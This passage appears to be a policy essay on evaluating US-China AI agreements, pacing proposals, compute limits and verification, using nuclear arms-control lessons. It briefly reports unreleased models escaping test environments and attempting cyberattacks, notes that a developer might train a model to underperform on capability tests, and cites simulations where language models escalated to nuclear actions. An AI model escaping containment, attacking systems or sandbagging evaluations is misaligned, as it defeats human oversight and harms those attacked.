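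The understanding might still be useful as insurance, since the temptation to hand decisions to machines could grow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The understanding as Bessent described it would not prevent this, because an officer who approves a machine's target list in ten seconds is still "involved".

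The evidence that AI could make a crisis worse comes from simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. Those models are long out of date, and a simulated leader has no generals or public opinion to restrain it. Liao himself says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

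### Judging the steps as confidence-building measures

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) proposes judging the American-Chinese steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding, and help rivals observe and talk to each other so that an accident is less likely to turn into a conflict. She argues that the steps are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

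Her distinction helps rule out two bad arguments: that the steps have failed because AI keeps improving, and that they have begun to control the competition. Fujimoto and Benz also separate the two kinds of agreement. They suspect it may be too early for arms control on AI because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and they see confidence-building measures as something to do in the meantime.

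A confidence-building measure, such as a channel for reporting AI incidents, can also fail and should be open to criticism. Its main purpose is to make accidents and wars less likely, which nobody can observe directly. Years without a crisis could mean that the channel worked or that no incident tested it. It is easier to check whether the two governments use the channel. Evaluators could count the serious incidents that become public and check how many the responsible government had already reported to the other, and how quickly.

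In the summer of 2026, unreleased American models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. If something similar happened in 2027 and Beijing learned about it from a newspaper, the channel would have failed at its most basic purpose. For this to be a fair test, the two governments would have to define what counts as an incident, and the summaries Lonergan quotes contain no such definition.

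Even this test needs a baseline, because Washington and Beijing have embassies and other lines of communication and might have exchanged some of the same warnings without the new channel. The channel's effect is the number of warnings that would otherwise have come late or not at all.

In a separate American step, Trump and six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it. It sets no pace or ceiling for AI development, so the only standards it could meet are a lower risk of accidents and better knowledge of what the companies are doing. If only a company's board sees the auditors' findings, neither the government nor rivals will learn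 much.

### The proposals to slow down

Some people want an agreement that would change the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Within days, the leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for slowing down. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Those promises would improve knowledge of what the companies are doing, but would not by themselves slow development.

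The hope that pacing would gain a year or two rests on the same kind of counterfactual claim that people made for SALT. That claim compares the date when AI reaches some level with the date when it would otherwise have reached it. Suppose capability doubles every four months without an agreement. To gain a year by the end of 2028, an agreement that began at the start of 2027 would have to stretch the doubling time to eight months for the whole two years. If the doubling time without an agreement were seven months, the same eight-month pace would gain only three months.

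Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that slows both countries.

China objects because an equal slowdown would make the American lead last longer. If China is six months behind when capability doubles every four months, the best American system is about 2.8 times as capable as the best Chinese one. If both countries then slow to a doubling every six months, the ratio stays at 2.8, but China needs nine months to reach the level the United States has already reached. Nixon and Kissinger faced a similar problem in 1971, when they decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers of missile defences.

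A threat of throttling also makes the deal harder to evaluate. Suppose Chinese capability would double every five months if Washington left it alone, every eight months if Washington throttled it, and every six months under a deal. Over two years, it would grow 28-fold, 8-fold or 16-fold, respectively. The deal therefore slows China if Washington was bluffing, but otherwise lets it grow faster than it would have without a deal. Bargaining chips such as the MX missile raise the same problem.

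Washington can already slow Chinese AI progress by restricting access to chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, the chip rules could be the cause, even if the two governments have reached an agreement on AI by then.

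### Why before-and-after comparisons would mislead

Suppose two countries sign an agreement that lengthens the doubling time of AI capability from four months to six. Over two years, capability grows 16-fold instead of 64-fold. Compared with a world without the agreement, this is a delay of eight months, since AI would otherwise have reached the same level after 16 months. Someone who only compares AI before and after the signing will miss this delay and call the agreement a failure, because capability still grew 16-fold.

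If the doubling time without the agreement would instead have been seven months, capability would have grown about 11-fold in two years, and the same agreement would appear to have sped AI up. Critics could say that it encouraged a race, as Schelling suspected arms talks did. The agreement and actual AI progress are the same in both cases, and only the baseline differs.

Published estimates differ by more than this. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's estimate in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) of how quickly this length doubles depends on where the trend starts. The next table uses each of its doubling times as the baseline for an agreement under which capability grew 16-fold in two years.

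| METR's trend | Doubling time | Two years' growth without the agreement | Apparent effect of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 290-fold | a delay of 12 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 48-fold | a delay of 7 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 13-fold | a gain in speed of 2 months |

The highest AI figure in the table is more than 20 times the lowest, a much wider range than American intelligence forecasters faced. Their high figure for the Soviet force in 1996, if Moscow chose to expand after leaving SALT II, was a quarter above their low one.

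The most recent trend may be the wrong baseline, as the American forecasts of Soviet modernisation showed. If AI progress slowed in 2027 because companies ran short of money or electricity, a baseline drawn from the 2024 trend would make any agreement signed in 2026 appear to have caused a slowdown that was coming anyway. A baseline could also be too low, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors and progress over the next few years could be faster than any trend since 2019 suggests.

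The level of capability is also uncertain. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR corrected its method and lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of four months, a 20 percent correction equals more than a month of progress, a large error when testing an agreement that is supposed to have gained eight months. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. Growth of 16-fold from there would mean tasks of 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. Confirming it would require a new set of tests, and results from old and new tests are hard to combine into one series.

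Governments would find these numbers even harder to obtain than outside testers do, because companies do not release all their models. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but the most capable AI system at any time may exist only inside one company. Without inspectors or evaluators who see such models, a test of an agreement's effect could measure only what companies had chosen to publish.

The baseline need not be a smooth curve either. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Under such deterrence, AI might advance slowly and erratically without any agreement. A pacing deal could then speed up progress by ending the sabotage, and the deal would probably still be an improvement.

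### Computing power and algorithms

Many proposals start with computing power because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. A limit on computing power alone would resemble the SALT I freeze, which capped launchers but let each side put more warheads on them.

Better algorithms are comparable to the extra warheads because they let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computing. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (2024) that the computing power used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Both estimates use models from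 before 2025, so current rates may differ.

| Over two years | Computing power | Gain from better algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | about 20-fold | 8-fold | about 160-fold |
| Computing power frozen | none | 8-fold | 8-fold |

On these figures, a freeze would stop a little under 60 percent of the growth, counted in doublings. That compares well with the SALT I freeze, which probably stopped few launchers. But a government that promised the public a freeze on AI would have to explain why systems had still improved as much as if companies had used eight times the computing power.

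As with MIRVs under SALT I, much of that remaining growth would have happened anyway, and only the extra effort that the limit causes counts as substitution. A company that could not buy more computing power would probably assign more people to algorithms. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a limit on a company's total computing could slow that work too. A limit only on the largest training runs would still let companies run many smaller experiments and use more computing power for each answer from a finished model.

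For a rule that covers training runs above some amount of computing power, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) suggests updating the threshold as algorithms improve. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, negotiators would have to halve the threshold every eight months, so after two years it would be an eighth of the original. It would be about a twenty-eighth at the fast end of their range and a little under a third at the slow end. Each government would have reasons to prefer one figure to another, just as both sides in START argued about how many warheads to assign to a bomber. A falling threshold also covers more companies and smaller data centres every year, making inspection harder.

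The alternative is to limit capability directly. One of Baker's examples is a rule that developers must stop training a large model once its offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective test. This would be closer to New START's count of actual warheads. It would also cover gains from better algorithms, but it depends on tests that both sides trust, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

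### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their main guide for military AI, but they cite three objections to the comparison from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building AI. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need a large industry, while AI is digital. And nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may change substantially during a single negotiation.

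The first objection means that a treaty would need domestic laws to bind companies, and Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Binding companies is not a new problem, however, since international inspectors already verify nuclear material throughout the civilian power industry. The second objection is strong against counting models, but the nuclear treaties also avoided counting what was hardest to see. They mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers and left stored warheads alone. Large clusters of AI chips are the nearest equivalent to a missile silo, as long as the most capable models need them.

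Speed is the most serious of the three. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, long enough for AI capability to grow about 180-fold if it doubled every four months. Delay contributed to the failure of the MIRV ban, even though that technology developed more slowly. An AI agreement that fixed its limits in the text could be obsolete before anyone signed it. Negotiators would have to agree on a procedure for changing the limits, which would matter more than the initial limits.

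Fujimoto and Benz also compare verifying AI agreements with verifying the INF Treaty, whose inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Physicists on both sides could agree on what the readings meant. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers have made progress in working out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. A rule such as "no systems that can do X" is therefore much harder to check than a rule about chips.

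Their case for arms control is less careful than their objections. They write that nuclear agreements have demonstrably made war less likely. That may be true, but the claim needs a baseline too.

The objections weaken any prediction that AI treaties will turn out like nuclear ones, but they do not affect the lesson about baselines, because an agreement on anything already growing quickly raises the same problem.

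### What verification would add

Baker reviewed how inspectors and intelligence agencies verified compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement: limits on American and Soviet or Russian forces, bans on spreading nuclear weapons to other states, and bans on testing. In each category, the strongest widely adopted verification system has had no known major failure. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, such as Russia's banned missile, and the systems detected all of them. Violations that nobody discovered would not appear in this record.

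Weaker inspection systems did worse. International inspectors at first concentrated on the nuclear facilities that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. An AI agreement that inspected only the data centres on a government's own list would have the same weakness.

Baker concludes that verification of rules on large-scale AI training could be manageable with substantial preparation. Companies would worry that inspectors might steal their models or data, so engineers would need to develop ways of checking chips without revealing what is running on them. Governments have accepted comparable risks before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those states accept for nuclear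 energy, although he thinks governments are less willing to pay for AI verification because AI security is a lower priority for them. He wrote this in 2023, and several incidents since then may have made governments more willing.

All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow tried on-site inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for strategic weapons. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system whose gaps governments could close quickly if they later decided to. The American-Chinese incident channel could help build habits of communication, but it verifies nothing. Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would be closer to what he describes, though only in one country.

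Verifying an AI agreement would tell each side what its rival was doing, the standard that INF, START I and New START met best. It would also supply the actual figures needed to estimate the agreement's effect. Analysts of Russia's force can at least fall back on its old declarations, but no such declarations exist for AI.

### What the parties could settle in advance

The parties to an AI agreement could write down their baselines at the start. For SALT and START, historians had to reconstruct the baselines decades later, partly from papers that an adviser happened to keep.

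The most important document for judging an AI agreement would be a pair of forecasts, one with the agreement and one without. American intelligence agencies produced such a pair for SALT II, but too late to inform the decision to leave the agreement, and they didn't say how likely the Soviets were to expand their arsenal. An AI forecast should include the probability of a buildup without the agreement, since an agreement that probably changes nothing can still be worth having as insurance. Several groups should produce the forecasts independently, because officials have an interest in the answer, as they did in the debate over SALT II.

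Suppose that on the day an agreement is signed, forecasters publish estimates that AI capability will grow between 11-fold and 64-fold over two years without the agreement, and between 8-fold and 16-fold with it. If capability then grows 9-fold, that is slower than any forecast without the agreement, which is good evidence that the agreement worked. If it grows 40-fold, the agreement has not held AI to the promised pace. If it grows 14-fold, the result fits both forecasts and is inconclusive. Publishing forecasts in advance cannot rule out an inconclusive result, but it stops either side from choosing a convenient baseline afterwards.

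The parties should also choose several measures, because task length, computing power in the largest training runs, and scores on tests of particular dangers such as cyberattack would each miss something. Together they would help to reveal substitution. If computing power stayed flat while task length kept doubling on schedule, effort would probably have shifted to algorithms. Records of incidents and of how quickly each side reported them would cover the risk of accidents, which the capability measures cannot track.

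Countries and companies outside the agreement could provide a comparison, as China did for the nuclear treaties. The comparison would be imperfect because outsiders learn from published research and the leading models. A slowdown among the leaders could therefore slow the outsiders too, and the comparison would then understate the agreement's effect.

Finally, an agreement needs a review date. After one year, capability would have grown 8-fold with a four-month doubling time, 4-fold with six months and 3.3-fold with seven. The gap between the six- and seven-month figures is about the size of METR's correction in March 2026, so judging the pace after one year would be premature. After two years, the figures would be 64, 16 and 11. Governments may not want to wait that long while AI is changing so quickly, so they could check incidents and compliance every few months and judge the pace after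 two years. They could even let the limits expire at that review unless both sides renewed them, though any inspections might then end too.

### Is slowing the right goal?

The American government thinks it would be a mistake for the United States to slow down. Bessent says American companies need to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use in cyberattacks. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If a lead helps to defend against attacks, an agreement that slowed the leader could make the world less safe even if it met the standard of slower growth. The strength of this argument depends on which states stay outside the agreement. Baker points out that those states would have to be cautious, far behind, or deterred in some way for the agreement to prevent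 harmful development.

Slowing AI also has a downside that slowing missile building did not. Hardly anyone outside the defence industry was worse off because the Soviet Union had fewer silos, but advances in AI could improve medicine and education. Limits that delay dangerous abilities might delay useful ones by just as long, unless they apply only to the dangerous ones.

An older argument from arms control, that the kind of weapon can matter more than the number, supports the same conclusion. By the same reasoning, a rule that kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions could be worth more than a general slowdown, even if it left the pace of AI progress unchanged. Such a rule would have to be much more specific than the understanding reached in Shenzhen.

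The case for slowing AI development rests on the possibility that nobody in any country can make very capable systems safe at the current pace. In an essay published on 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times as capable as people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. If they are right, banning a few dangerous uses would not be enough, because the danger would come from the systems' general ability, and a lead over China would not protect the country that held it.

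The time an agreement gains is valuable only if people use it. Suppose an agreement delays a dangerous ability by eight months, and the safety research needed to make that ability manageable will take another year. The delay helps if the research continues at its usual speed. If the researchers depend on the newest models, or if companies cut safety budgets because they feel less urgency, the research slows too and the agreement gains less than eight months of useful time. The parties could therefore also publish a forecast for safety work, such as how many months it takes to test a new model properly and whether that time is getting shorter.
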